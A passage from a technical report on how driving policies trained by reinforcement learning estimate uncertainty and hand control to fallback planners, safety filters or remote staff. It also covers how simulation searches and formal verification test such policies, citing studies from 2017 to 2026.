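This second result matters less for ranking inputs by uncertainty. Changing α multiplies the variance by the same factor for every input, so inputs with a larger unconstrained part still get higher estimates. This may not hold for deep networks, but *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (2025) reports that ensembles with independent starting weights give estimates that correlate well with the true errors in reinforcement learning. That finding is compatible with the second result, because estimates can correlate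 well with errors and still have the wrong scale.

### Separating the two kinds of uncertainty

Hoel and colleagues' truck uses separate thresholds for model (epistemic) and environmental (aleatoric) uncertainty, which is useful only if the two estimates respond to different things. De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues tested whether they do in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2026), using mostly image classifiers. They varied the amount of training data, which should affect only the epistemic estimate. Separately, they replaced a growing share of the labels with random ones, which should affect only the aleatoric estimate.

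They then measured how strongly each estimate followed the errors caused by the other kind of uncertainty. The ideal correlation is zero:

| Ensemble | Epistemic estimate and label noise | Aleatoric estimate and lack of data |
|---|---|---|
| Large image dataset, trained from scratch | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| Small image dataset, trained from scratch | 0.31 | −0.90 |
| Small image dataset, fine-tuned from one network | Above 0.9 | Above 0.9 |

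On the large dataset, the epistemic estimate passed the test but the aleatoric one failed. This failure is unsurprising, because a network with little training can't estimate how noisy its task is. So the aleatoric estimate is least reliable where epistemic uncertainty is high.

The fine-tuned ensemble's estimates barely separated the two kinds. Its three networks started from identical weights and produced very similar outputs. A developer who fine-tunes several copies of one driving network to save computation could have the same problem.

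Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, discuss the experiment on twelve estimation methods in which aleatoric and epistemic estimates rose and fell together. The aleatoric estimates were about as good at flagging unfamiliar inputs as the epistemic ones, which are meant for that task. De Jong and colleagues reply that correlated estimates aren't necessarily faulty, since the inputs that are hardest to classify may also be the rarest. They avoided this ambiguity by changing one kind of uncertainty at a time, but they measured averages over whole datasets, not individual cases.

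Hoel and colleagues' junction results are more encouraging. The model test removed the last collisions with much less delay than a stricter environmental test, which suggests that the two tests responded to different situations.

### Seven estimators with nearly the same decisions

A more elaborate estimator may also make little difference to what a robot does. *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle, 2026) studied robots that act when their uncertainty is below a threshold and otherwise defer to a fallback. It compared seven uncertainty scores. Four were simple formulas applied to one network's output probabilities, two used dropout, and one used an ensemble of three networks.

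The networks had to recognize human activities from cameras and wearable sensors, not drive a car. On one dataset, Gaus and colleagues set each score's threshold so that the robot would act equally often with all of them. Each of the other six scores then led to the same decision as the entropy of the single network's probabilities in 97.8–99.5% of cases.

The choice of threshold mattered far more than the choice of formula. Acting only on the most confident 10% of cases reduced the error rate from 36.5% to 19.9%, while switching between two of the simple formulas changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The team also connected the decisions to a basic navigation simulator, using an arbitrary rule to turn activities into left, right and straight ahead. As looser thresholds let the robot act more often, its collision rate rose from 7% to 35%.

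None of the uncertainty scores ranked errors reliably until the network's accuracy exceeded about 33%, 58% or 70%, depending on the dataset. If the same holds for driving, an uncertainty estimate could help predict failures on ordinary roads but not at a type of junction that the policy handles badly.

High agreement between the scores is weak evidence that they detect rare failures. At 97.8% agreement, decisions still differ in about 41 of the 1,875 test cases, and those could include the few that matter most. All seven scores could also miss the same failure.

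When Gaus and colleagues withheld some activities from training, entropy detected them no better than guessing, with an AUROC between 35% and 49%. On the dataset with the lowest figure, the network gave its top answer an average probability of 74% for new activities and 66% for familiar ones. The new activities probably resembled familiar ones, so the network assigned them to the nearest category it knew with high confidence. A driving policy could similarly treat a tram as a long lorry and expect it to steer around an obstacle. An ensemble with fixed priors might have done better, but the team reports this test only for a single network's probabilities.

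### Why a wrong reward causes no disagreement

Disagreement reveals only the errors that differ between networks. Network k's estimate for an action can be written as:

Qₖ = Q_intended + b + eₖ

Q_intended is the value that the action would have under the reward the developer should have written. The shared error b is the same for every network, while eₖ is network k's own error. The variance between the networks is then:

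Varₖ(Qₖ) = Varₖ(eₖ)

Disagreement between networks does not reveal an error they all share, so ten networks trained on the faulty traffic-light reward would all agree on the detour around the red line.

Marvi and colleagues acknowledge that their policy may break right-of-way and lane-keeping rules because its reward covers neither. Their failure statistics also omit these violations, counting only collisions, leaving the road and not finishing. A car that takes another driver's right of way without hitting anyone counts as a success, so even a perfect score on their calibration test would not show that the uncertainty estimate predicts such behaviour.

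Ten networks can share an error because the simulator's tyre grip is unrealistic, or because they are all too small to represent the situation. To find a shared error, engineers need a comparison from outside the training setup, such as traffic law, recorded human driving or measurements from a real vehicle.

### Ranking, training and single decisions

The evidence best supports using uncertainty estimates to rank cases for review. An engineer who has time to review 1,000 of 10,000 simulated drives like those in Marvi and colleagues' test would find about 150 failures by choosing the most uncertain drives, compared with 24–36 by choosing at random. The scale of the estimates doesn't affect the ranking, and a false alarm wastes only some reviewing time. But 38–58% of the failures would be among the other 9,000 drives, so the engineer should also review a random sample of those.

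Uncertainty can also help to choose training situations, but the benefit depends on how the method is set up. In Marvi and colleagues' scheme, half of the simulated cars try to make their neighbours uncertain. It scored 99.41% on Waymo scenes, only 0.12 percentage points above ordinary self-play. The score fell to 99.18%, slightly below ordinary self-play, when the network received no signal for which cars had this role, and to 98.84% when the team skipped an initial period of ordinary training. The best version reached its goal more often on Waymo than the ordinary policy, but it also collided slightly more often, in 2.25% of cases compared with 1.92%. The method can find only the weaknesses that the simulator can expose.

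Uncertainty estimates are least suited to showing that a single decision is safe. About one car in 100 failed even in the least uncertain tenth of Marvi and colleagues' records, and the networks in an ensemble may give similar outputs because they share an error. High uncertainty is a good reason to doubt a decision, but low uncertainty is much weaker evidence that the decision is safe. Before relying on low uncertainty, a developer would have to measure how often low-uncertainty decisions fail in the traffic where the car will drive. Even then, the failure rate would describe the group and could not show whether the next decision will fail.

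## What should the car do when its policy is uncertain?

When a driving policy is uncertain, the car can hand control to a simpler, rule-based planner, leave larger gaps, stop, or ask a person for help. None of these is always safer than carrying on. The planner may handle the situation worse, and a car that stops in the middle lane of a fast road becomes a hazard.

Engineers call the basic arrangement the Simplex architecture. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it combines a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee, a simpler, safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. Engineers have to design the switching rule separately for each system.

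### Ten networks vote

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues at Tsinghua University proposed uncertainty-bound reinforcement learning (UBRL), a switching rule for driving policies. The car uses the learned policy only where it probably does better than a particular rule-based planner.

Ten times a second, the planner generates seven candidate trajectories, each six seconds long. It predicts where other vehicles will go, for example by assuming they continue straight at a constant speed, and rejects any trajectory that would hit them. It then follows the remaining trajectory with the best combination of comfort, speed and closeness to the route. If none remains, it brakes. The learned policy chooses from the same kind of trajectories and can also choose to brake.

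Ten networks, trained on different random selections of the records, estimate the value of each action. For every action, the program counts how many networks value it above the planner's choice. The action with the most votes becomes the learned policy's proposal. The car follows that proposal, a, instead of the planner's action, b, only if all of these conditions hold:

share of networks with Qₖ(s, a) > Qₖ(s, b) is above p

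Q̄(s, a) ≥ Q̄(s, b)

N(s, a) ≥ n and N(s, b) ≥ n

Here Q̄ is the average over the ten networks, N is the number of times that action was used in a similar state during training, and the developer chooses p and n.

Suppose all ten networks value the planner's action, "wait", at 0.70, and the proposal is "go". The developer has set p to 50% and n to 40, and training has used "wait" often enough:

| Values for "go" | Votes for "go" | Average value | Times trained | Who drives |
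|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven networks: 0.80; three: 0.50 | 7 | 0.71 | 200 | Learned policy |
| Seven networks: 0.80; three: 0.40 | 7 | 0.68 | 200 | Planner |
| Three networks: 1.00; seven: 0.65 | 3 | 0.76 | 200 | Planner |
| Seven networks: 0.80; three: 0.50 | 7 | 0.71 | 12 | Planner |

The average can block an action that a minority of networks score very low, while the vote can block one whose average is high only because a few networks score it very high. The training count can block an action even when all ten networks favour it.

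The count also has weaknesses. It measures how often training used an experience, so a single record replayed 40 times would pass. Zhou and colleagues divide the range of each input into ten steps to decide which states are similar. With 12 inputs, this creates a trillion possible cells, so nearly every state in busy traffic could count as new.

### A left turn in simulation

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on a left turn at a T-junction without traffic lights in the CARLA simulator. Cars came from both directions, reacted to the automated car and varied in behaviour. Each test consisted of 1,000 attempts, and an attempt failed if the car collided or stood still for about five seconds.

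The combined system's success rate rose from 67.2% to 94.8% during training. The system beat the planner at every stage, so the planner alone must have succeeded in at most about two thirds of attempts. A learned policy without a fallback did worse than the planner until about 120,000 training steps, and levelled off after about 200,000.

In one run, the learned policy was driving while the variance between the ten networks was 0.0073. Within 0.2 seconds, the variance had risen to 0.0278. The learned policy would have accelerated to more than 5 metres per second, possibly into a car turning left ahead, but the planner took over and braked almost to a standstill. After 0.6 seconds, the learned policy resumed control and completed the turn.

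The agent had never taken the rejected action in a similar state during training, so the count alone would have triggered the handover, and the example doesn't show that the vote was necessary. Tests of the thresholds also leave the vote's contribution unclear. With the fully trained networks, raising p above 40% reduced the success rate, and lowering it below that made little difference. Requiring a minimum training count, n, did improve results, although success could fall again when n exceeded about 80.

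The success rate also doesn't distinguish collisions from getting stuck. Zhou and colleagues' reward didn't either, since it was 1 for completing the turn and 0 for both kinds of failure. Suppose the planner gets stuck in 100 of 1,000 attempts, and the learned policy turns those into 60 successful crossings and 40 crashes. The success rate rises by six percentage points, and training on this reward favors the change despite the 40 crashes.

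### Does the method guarantee an improvement?

Zhou and colleagues state that UBRL guarantees better performance than the planner. The case for this rests on an unusual training target:

target = r + γ × Q(s′, planner's action in s′)

A standard deep Q-network uses the highest estimated value in the next state, s′. Here, Q instead measures the return from taking one action and then letting the planner drive. Write V_b for the planner's value, Q_b for the exact value of an action followed by the planner, and u for the combined policy. If u never picks an action with a lower Q_b than the planner's own, then:

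V_b(s) ≤ Q_b(s, u(s)) = E[r + γV_b(s′)] ≤ E[r + γQ_b(s′, u(s′))] ≤ … ≤ V_u(s)

Replacing one of the planner's actions with a good substitute is at least as good as letting the planner drive throughout. The same is true in each later state, so the combined policy is at least as good as the planner overall.

This target takes no maximum, so it avoids one way that overestimates spread to earlier states. It also accounts for the fallback planner's abilities, so "go" gets a low value if it leads to a position from which the planner would crash. However, the networks value each action as if the planner will take control a tenth of a second later, so they may undervalue a manoeuvre that only the learned policy would finish.

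The inequalities require exact values, but the car has only estimates from the networks whose reliability is in question. If each estimate can be wrong by up to ε, the chosen action may be worse than the planner's by up to 2ε, and the total loss can reach 2ε/(1 − γ). Zhou and colleagues set γ to 0.995, so an error of 0.01 allows a loss of 4. The return can never exceed 1, so the guarantee is meaningless. In their best-trained example, the variance between the networks is 0.005, a standard deviation of about 0.07.

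That is a worst case, because an error that raises a network's values for both actions equally doesn't change its vote, and errors in different states may partly cancel. But all ten networks can also make the same mistake about which action is better, and then their unanimous vote is wrong. The experiment shows only that the combined system outperformed one planner at one simulated junction.

### Fixed rules that check every action

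A fixed safety rule doesn't depend on the policy's estimate of its own uncertainty, so it can catch a mistake that all ten networks agree on. The best-known set of such rules is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Mobileye uses as its outer boundary. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) introduced RSS as a mathematical version of the legal duty of care.

For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is:

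d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

Here v is the speed of the car behind and w that of the car in front. The car behind may accelerate at up to a during its response time ρ, and then brakes at b or harder. The car in front may brake at up to B. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. Suppose both cars drive at 20 metres per second, ρ is one second, and a, b and B are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared. The car behind then needs a gap of 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres, which takes about 2.8 seconds to cover at 20 metres per second.

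There is a similar formula for sideways distance. As *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) explains, a situation counts as dangerous when both distances are too short, and the car must then make a "proper response", such as braking.

The formal promise depends on every vehicle following the rules. *ScenePilot* (2026) notes that traffic should then be free of accidents, and that the distances are intentionally conservative. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) gives an example in which a pedestrian and a car collide even though the rules classify the behaviour being examined as proper at every step.

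Conservative distances also cause a lot of braking. *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) added an RSS safeguard to a simple car-following model and tested it in simulated traffic with an artificially high rate of dangerous events. With RSS, the car had 8.5 collisions and 92.6 hard-braking events per 1,000 kilometres, compared with 7.5 and 58.3 with a learned safeguard that also accounted for the vehicle behind. For ordinary traffic, the study estimated 8.0 collisions per million kilometres with RSS and 4.8 with the learned safeguard.

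A simpler rule can still prevent many crashes. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) combines a rule-based planner with one trained mainly on human driving. The system rejects any plan that it predicts will cause an at-fault collision within two seconds, and brakes hard if it rejects both plans. In 1,118 nuPlan scenarios, this check reduced at-fault collisions from 40 to 16. The researchers blamed ten of those 16 on flaws in the benchmark that no planner could have overcome.

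*AutoAgent0* (2026) compared several safeguards around the same learned planner, which was not trained by reinforcement learning, on 160 CARLA routes. Half of the routes contained unfamiliar versions of the situations in the other half:

| Safeguard | Success, familiar routes | Success, unfamiliar routes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 52.5% |
| Braking under RSS | 66.2% | 45.0% |
| Braking when the planner's scores are uncertain | 60.0% | 32.5% |
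| Rule check plus recovery manoeuvres | 82.5% | 85.0% |

The uncertainty monitor did worst where it should have been most useful. It used the scores that a single planner gave its candidate plans, not disagreement within an ensemble, so the result doesn't count directly against ensembles. With the safeguards that only braked, the car avoided crashes but often failed to reach its destination. In a related test, a rule check cut collisions from 0.445 to 0.095 per route, but success also fell, from 63.4% to 60.0%.

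### Limits that tighten with uncertainty

Li and colleagues try to avoid both extremes with a safety filter that they adjust to the policy's uncertainty. The filter, part of their Risk-sensitive and Uncertainty-aware Decision-making and Control (RUDC) framework, makes the smallest correction to the car's controls that satisfies a safety limit.

The limit is a *control barrier function*, which measures how much room the car has left:

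h = (distance to the other vehicle)² − (required distance)²

A simplified fixed rule says that h may shrink by at most 10% per step, so it can approach zero but never cross it. RUDC adds an adjustable term, δ:

next h ≥ 0.9h − δ

Suppose h is 4 square metres. The fixed rule requires at least 3.6 at the next step. If the policy is confident and δ is 1, then 2.6 is enough. If it is very uncertain and δ is −1, the next value must be at least 4.6, so the car has to move away.

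Li and colleagues make δ positive whenever uncertainty is below its 95th percentile, so the limit is looser than the fixed rule in about 95% of decisions like those used to set the percentile. With h at 0.5 and δ at 1, for example, the rule allows h to fall to −0.55, which is inside the required distance. That distance includes a buffer, so the cars would not necessarily touch, but the formal guarantee no longer holds.

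The results on random routes through a simulated junction were:

| Version | Success | Stuck | Collisions and other violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety limits | 89.4% | 0.1% | 10.1% |
| Fixed limits | 9.2% | 86.2% | 4.6% |
| Limits adjusted to uncertainty | 92.3% | 3.2% | 4.5% |
| Separate recovery policy above a risk threshold | 43.0% | 42.0% | 15.0% |

The first three rows use variants of the same method. The adjustable limits more than halved violations without stopping traffic, and in denser traffic they reduced violations from 15.5% to 7.9%. The last row uses a different method, which switches to a recovery policy when the estimated risk of a violation is too high.

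The comparison with fixed limits is less informative than it looks because the limits also applied during training, when the car stood still so much that it gathered little experience of crossing. Its 9.2% success rate may therefore reflect a poor policy as well as an overcautious filter. Li and colleagues also report no results for a looser fixed limit, which might have produced some of the same gain, since their method relaxes the rule most of the time.

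In one test, three crashed cars blocked the junction, which was rare in training. Uncertainty rose sharply as the car approached. The filter made it brake and creep around the crashed cars, then relaxed its limits once the car was past. Li and colleagues acknowledge that in other cases the filter may require more braking or steering than the car can deliver, leaving no action that satisfies it.

### Asking an expert during training

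A developer can also use uncertainty before the car reaches the road. Abouelazm and colleagues let an expert take over whenever the policy is uncertain. Their expert is CARLA's traffic controller, which has access to the exact position of every vehicle.

The benefit depended on how long the expert stayed in control. In fairly dense traffic, the success rate rose from 67% to about 74% when the expert drove for five steps and then could not intervene for the next five. When the expert took over for one step at a time, the success rate was 67.3%, almost the same as without advice. A single corrective action doesn't show the policy how to complete the manoeuvre.

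Allowing advice in up to half of the training steps gave the best result. With a limit of three quarters, success fell to 64.2%, and in the densest traffic it fell to 47.1%, compared with 55.3% for no advice. Abouelazm and colleagues attribute this to overreliance on the expert. Results varied by several percentage points between runs, so the exact best settings are uncertain.

Expert advice during training teaches the car to handle situations that the simulator can produce. It gives the car no fallback in a new situation on the road, where the expert isn't available. The researchers also added a stopping rule for driving after training, but it responds to environmental uncertainty, not model uncertainty. The rule raised the success rate from 60.7% to 67.2% in the densest traffic, a larger gain than in lighter traffic.

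### Switching too often or too late

Mixing two safe plans can be unsafe. Suppose a car driving at 10 metres per second is 30 metres from the point where its path crosses another car's, and the other car will reach that point in three seconds. If the first car accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, it arrives after 2.4 seconds and passes in front. If it brakes at the same rate, it stops after 25 metres. If it keeps alternating between the two, its speed stays at about 10 metres per second and it arrives at the same time as the other car.

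With a single threshold, the car can switch back and forth between the learned policy and its fallback when uncertainty stays close to that threshold. A developer can set a lower threshold for returning to the learned policy than for leaving it, or make the car commit to a plan for a minimum time, much as Abouelazm and colleagues do with their expert. Zhou and colleagues make every new trajectory continue from the car's planned position, speed and acceleration, which prevents sudden jerks but doesn't stop the car from repeatedly changing plans. Le Large and colleagues choose the better-scoring plan at every step. Their combined system matched or beat both of its planners in 10 of 14 types of scenario, but in the other four, occasional switches to the weaker planner lowered its score by up to 2.4 points out of 100.

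A late handover is also dangerous, because the fallback may no longer be able to prevent a crash. Hoel and colleagues' truck does not act on an uncertainty warning once it can't stop before the junction. More generally, the monitor has to switch to the fallback while the fallback can still recover.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) measured how far a fault could push a simulated vehicle off its path before a backup controller had to take over. One controller could recover the vehicle from an average of 0.41 metres off the path. Another brought it back faster but could recover from fewer positions, so it had to take over earlier. Starting with the first controller and switching to the second as the error shrank allowed an average deviation of 0.44 metres and still gave a fast recovery. The learned policy therefore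 has less room to drive when its fallback can recover from fewer positions.

Road conditions can reduce the car's margin for stopping without any change in the software. Le Large and colleagues' check looks two seconds ahead. If it detects a stationary obstacle at that distance, the car can stop in time if its speed in metres per second is no more than four times its braking rate in metres per second squared. With their emergency braking of 8 metres per second squared, the limit is 32 metres per second, or 115 kilometres per hour. If a wet road allows only half that braking, the limit falls to 58 kilometres per hour.

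### When the fallback has the same weakness

A second planner adds the most protection if it fails in different situations from the first. In Le Large and colleagues' tests, the check rejected the learned planner's proposal in 0.37% of time steps and the rule-based fallback planner's in 0.45%. If these rejections were independent, the check would reject both proposals in about 0.0017% of steps. It rejected both in 0.12%, about 70 times as often. When it rejected the learned planner's proposal, it also rejected the fallback planner's in almost a third of cases.

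Some situations are hard for any planner, but planners can also share an assumption. The rule-based planner and the safety check in that study both predict that other vehicles will keep their present velocity, as does RUDC's safety filter. Zhou and colleagues name a similar prediction for their planner. If an oncoming car suddenly turns across the road, both the learned policy and the fallback may misjudge it, the policy because such turns were rare in training and the fallback because it assumes constant velocity.

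The fallback can still help when its weaknesses differ from the learned policy's. The rule-based safeguards in the CW-Net car stopped it for a cyclist the learned planner had not responded to. In Le Large and colleagues' tests on InterPlan, each planner alone scored zero on scenes with crashed cars in the road, but the combined system scored 29.8 out of 100.

Distelzweig and colleagues reverse the usual roles by having a rule-based planner drive, with a policy trained with PPO as the fallback. The planner compares 15 candidate plans, and the policy takes over if every one of them would cause a collision, leave the road or make no progress. The planner can't change lanes, so the policy may get past obstacles that would stop the planner. But the policy then takes control only in difficult situations, where its value estimates may also be least reliable.

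### Why stopping can be dangerous

Safety engineers distinguish between stopping and reaching a *minimal risk condition*, such as standing safely on the hard shoulder. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes methods that can prove a system will switch to the correct fallback when it detects a fault. It remains difficult to show that a real vehicle will then complete a high-speed emergency stop safely.

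According to Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026), more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped because of what police called a system malfunction. Some stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides, and some passengers were afraid to get out. Nobody reported injuries. The police did not say what had malfunctioned, so there is no evidence that model uncertainty was the cause. But a policy that stops the car wherever it becomes uncertain could put passengers in the same position.

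Even where stopping is safe, the car needs a way to start again. In CARLA tests reported in *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), safety layers stopped the car before an obstacle in its lane. The test ended as soon as the car stopped, so none of them could complete the route. In a separate test, a planner that received the safety layer's constraints earlier could replan and often reached its destination.

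*AutoAgent0* adds recovery manoeuvres such as creeping forward, steering around an obstacle and reversing. A general-purpose vision-language model chooses one, and the same safety rules check it before the car moves. The success rate was 83.4%, up from 74.0% for a version whose only fallback was a cautious stop. Collisions also rose, from 0.050 to 0.145 per route, because moving past an obstacle is riskier than waiting. When the program picked manoeuvres at random, collisions rose to 0.210 and success fell slightly. The language model needs seconds to decide, which is acceptable when the car is stationary but too slow when it is about to hit something.

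### Handing over to a person

The same delay limits what a human can do. In Zhou and colleagues' braking example, the variance between the networks almost quadrupled within 0.2 seconds. Nobody could notice a warning, understand the scene and take control in that time, so the car has to brake by itself and can request human help only afterwards.

Waymo's remote staff respond to requests from the driving software, which continues to drive the car. Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026) reports about 70 of these assistants, with average communication delays of 150 milliseconds from the United States and 250 from abroad. At 15 metres per second, a car travels less than 4 metres in 250 milliseconds. The time a person needs to become available and understand the scene probably matters far more.

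Answers can be delayed when many cars request confirmation at once, as happened during a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests delayed the answers, and stationary cars added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service until the next day.

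Suppose a fleet of 2,500 cars has 70 assistants on duty, and each request takes 30 seconds. If every car asks once an hour at a random time, about 42 requests arrive per minute and the assistants can answer 140. If a blackout makes a tenth of the fleet ask at the same moment, 180 cars wait, the last 40 of them for a minute and a half. Cars with the same policy tend to become uncertain in the same situations, so a developer can't plan staffing from the average number of requests.

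Physical help takes even longer. In Wuhan, a screen showed one passenger a message that staff would arrive in about five minutes, but nobody came, and the passenger eventually got out alone. According to Blasting News, a Waymo car stuck near a roadside fire in Redwood City stayed there until a highway patrol officer drove it away, about 30 minutes after the call.

Remote staff can also be wrong. The same report describes an assistant who told a Waymo car to drive past a school bus with its warning lights flashing. The car therefore needs to apply the same safety checks to a person's answer as to the policy's own plan, and it needs somewhere safe to wait until an answer arrives.

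## Can testing find the failures before cars are on the road?

Testing can find many failures, but it can't show that none are left. Road tests must cover enormous distances to establish a low failure rate. Searches in simulation find failures much faster, but only the kinds the search program can produce.

### How many kilometres are enough?

Suppose a policy fails with probability p in each kilometre, independently of the others. The chance that it drives n kilometres without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn). After n failure-free kilometres, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

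e^(−pn) = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

To show with 95% confidence that a policy causes fewer than one fatal crash per 100 million kilometres, a developer needs 300 million kilometres of driving without a fatal crash. A hundred test cars, each covering 300 kilometres a day, would take about 27 years. If one fatal crash happens during testing, the required distance rises to about 470 million kilometres.

The bound is also of little use for judging how safely a car handles any one rare situation. If a car meets a flooded high-speed road once in 10 million kilometres, it will meet about 30 in 300 million. Even if it handles all 30 correctly, it could still fail on as many as one in ten such roads.

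A software update weakens the evidence because the old policy drove the failure-free kilometres. Retraining can change a network's behaviour in situations where the developer did not mean to change it. Suppose the old version had one fatal crash per 100 million kilometres, and engineers think there is a 5% chance that the update made such crashes a hundred times as common. The expected rate is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 100, or about six per 100 million kilometres. About 3 million failure-free kilometres would rule out the hundredfold increase, but ruling out a doubling would take 150 million. A developer who updates the software every month may never drive that far with one version.

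The calculation also assumes that future driving resembles the test driving. Tests on city streets don't bound the failure rate on freeways, and tests from a dry year don't bound it during floods.

### How a search for failures works

Simulation makes it easy to test a policy over many kilometres, but most of them are as uneventful as real ones. A failure search therefore changes the traffic until the policy fails. Uncertainty estimates can suggest which situations to test, but most recent searches instead let a simulated opponent control another vehicle.

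The opponent has to behave plausibly, or it could simply drive straight at the car. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) presents a method called ADV-0 that balances danger against plausibility. A model of ordinary traffic proposes trajectories for the opponent, and the program estimates the return that the driving policy would earn against each one. It aims to select trajectories in proportion to:

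probability in ordinary traffic × e^(−J/τ)

Here J is the policy's return and τ sets how strongly the search favours danger. Suppose another car stays in its lane 95% of the time, leaving the policy a return of 5, and cuts in 5% of the time, leaving a return of 2. With τ = 1, the search picks the cut-in 51% of the time. ADV-0 also retrains the traffic model as it goes, so that the model generates more trajectories that lower the current policy's return. Because ADV-0 uses the whole return, it can find failures such as stalling at a junction as well as crashes.

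A plausible opponent can still cause a crash that nobody could have avoided, and such a crash reveals no fault in the policy. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, a study led by Huawei, therefore build a check for avoidability into the search:

1. The program starts with an ordinary scene and chooses an opponent, such as the car ahead.
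2. It changes the opponent's path as little as possible, until the car under test would be in danger if it did not react.
3. It fixes the opponent's path and looks for a safe response that begins only after the danger has become visible.
4. Separate programs check that the scenario is dangerous, that the opponent stays on the road, and that the response avoids a collision.

The order of the steps matters. With the steps kept apart, 284 of 400 attempts (71%) produced a valid scenario. When the researchers let the program move the opponent while it was looking for a safe response, the share fell to 1%, because the program mostly moved the opponent out of the way. In all 284 valid scenarios, the car could have avoided the crash by carrying on as before until shortly after the danger appeared and then braking gently in its lane, at no more than 2 metres per second squared.

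### What the searches found in 2026

Zeng and colleagues ran two learned planners on 100 of these scenarios from each of two datasets, and on the original scenes. They counted at-fault collisions and departures from the road as failures:

| Dataset | Planner | Original scenes | Generated scenarios | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | Diffusion Planner | 0% | 6% | 5 |
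| nuScenes | Flow Planner | 2% | 17% | 15 |
| CommonRoad | Diffusion Planner | 3% | 13% | 10 |
| CommonRoad | Flow Planner | 4% | 18% | 15 |

Because of rounding, some increases differ by a point from the gap between the rates shown. Almost all the added failures were collisions with the opponent. Diffusion Planner learned by imitating recorded driving, not by reinforcement learning, and Flow Planner belongs to the same family of generative planners. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence about policies trained by reinforcement learning. A simple reactive planner's failure rate on CommonRoad also rose, from 1% to 8%, so the weakness is not limited to learned planners.

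These rates depend heavily on how hard the search makes the test. When the researchers required the car ahead to brake more sharply and come to a stop, Flow Planner failed on 57% of the CommonRoad braking scenarios, compared with 14% of the milder versions. Diffusion Planner's rate rose from 9% to 28%. A failure rate from a search doesn't measure the failure rate on the road, because nobody knows how often such scenarios occur there.

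The ADV-0 study tested a reinforcement learning policy trained with PPO, which collided in 16.8% of scenes with replayed traffic and 40.7% of the scenarios that ADV-0 generated. Some of the crashes in the generated scenarios may have been unavoidable, because ADV-0's search only requires the opponent to behave much like ordinary traffic, a weaker condition than Zeng and colleagues' check. The collision rate of IDM, the car-following formula, also rose, from 19.0% to 45.8%.

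Good results in ordinary traffic did not predict good results when another car drove dangerously. *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (Pal, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested two planners that had learned from a million scenes of human driving, again without reinforcement learning. In 25 nuPlan scenes, both had an at-fault collision rate of 4%. When another car was made to cut in and brake, the rates rose to 23% and 26%. The planner that scored higher in ordinary traffic fell from 84.7 out of 100 to 54.0, while the other fell from 80.5 to 67.3. Neither tried to steer around the danger. The sample is small, and the researchers picked the scenes by hand, so the ranking could change with other scenes.

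### From finding failures to fixing them

Developers can train a policy on the failures that a search finds. *Evaluation as Evolution* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) alternates between searching and training, so that the search follows the policy's weaknesses as they change. ADV-0 does the same. Averaged over six reinforcement learning algorithms, policies trained with ADV-0 had a crash rate of 28.9% under its own attacks, compared with 37.4% for policies trained on replayed traffic. Crashes also fell under three other kinds of attack and in ordinary replayed traffic, where the rate dropped from 20.9% to 15.9%. So the policies had learned more than how to handle the attacks they were trained on, but they still crashed often.

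What the policy learns from a failure depends on the response it is trained to imitate. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Diffusion Planner on 1,121 generated scenarios, each paired with a safe response. The failure rate on a set of difficult test scenarios fell only from 36.8% to 34.0%. When the responses also kept a gap of 1.5 seconds to the vehicle ahead, the rate fell to 26.7%, but the planner became more cautious everywhere and covered less ground in ordinary scenes.

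The bigger limitation is that a search leaves out many of the situations that lead to crashes. The American road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), sorts these situations into 37 types. Zeng and colleagues could express 16 of them with public data and produced valid scenarios for 11, which account for 46.9% of crashes. The types they left out include those that involve an animal, an object or a single vehicle. A search that only moves other road users also can't test how a driving policy handles a flooded road.

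### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification replaces samples with a proof that covers every input in a stated range. Suppose a small network computes how much more it values "stop" than "go" from the speed v of a crossing car and its distance d:

D = 2 × max(0, v − 10) − max(0, d − 25) + 1

If v lies between 14 and 16 metres per second and d between 20 and 30 metres, the first max is between 4 and 6 and the second is between 0 and 5. D is therefore at least 2 × 4 − 5 + 1 = 4, so the truck stops for every combination in the range. No finite number of test drives could prove this. If the range also includes cars at 11 metres per second, the lower bound drops to −2. The truck does go when such a car is 30 metres away, so attempting the proof has revealed a failure.

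In a deep network, these simple bounds quickly become too loose, and a verifier must split the problem into cases. Each max can be on or off, so 300 of them allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, though good methods can rule out most of these without checking each one. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks of about that size, and showed that the general problem is NP-complete, meaning no known method solves every case efficiently. Later tools handle much larger networks, usually for narrower questions, such as whether a small change to one input can alter the output.

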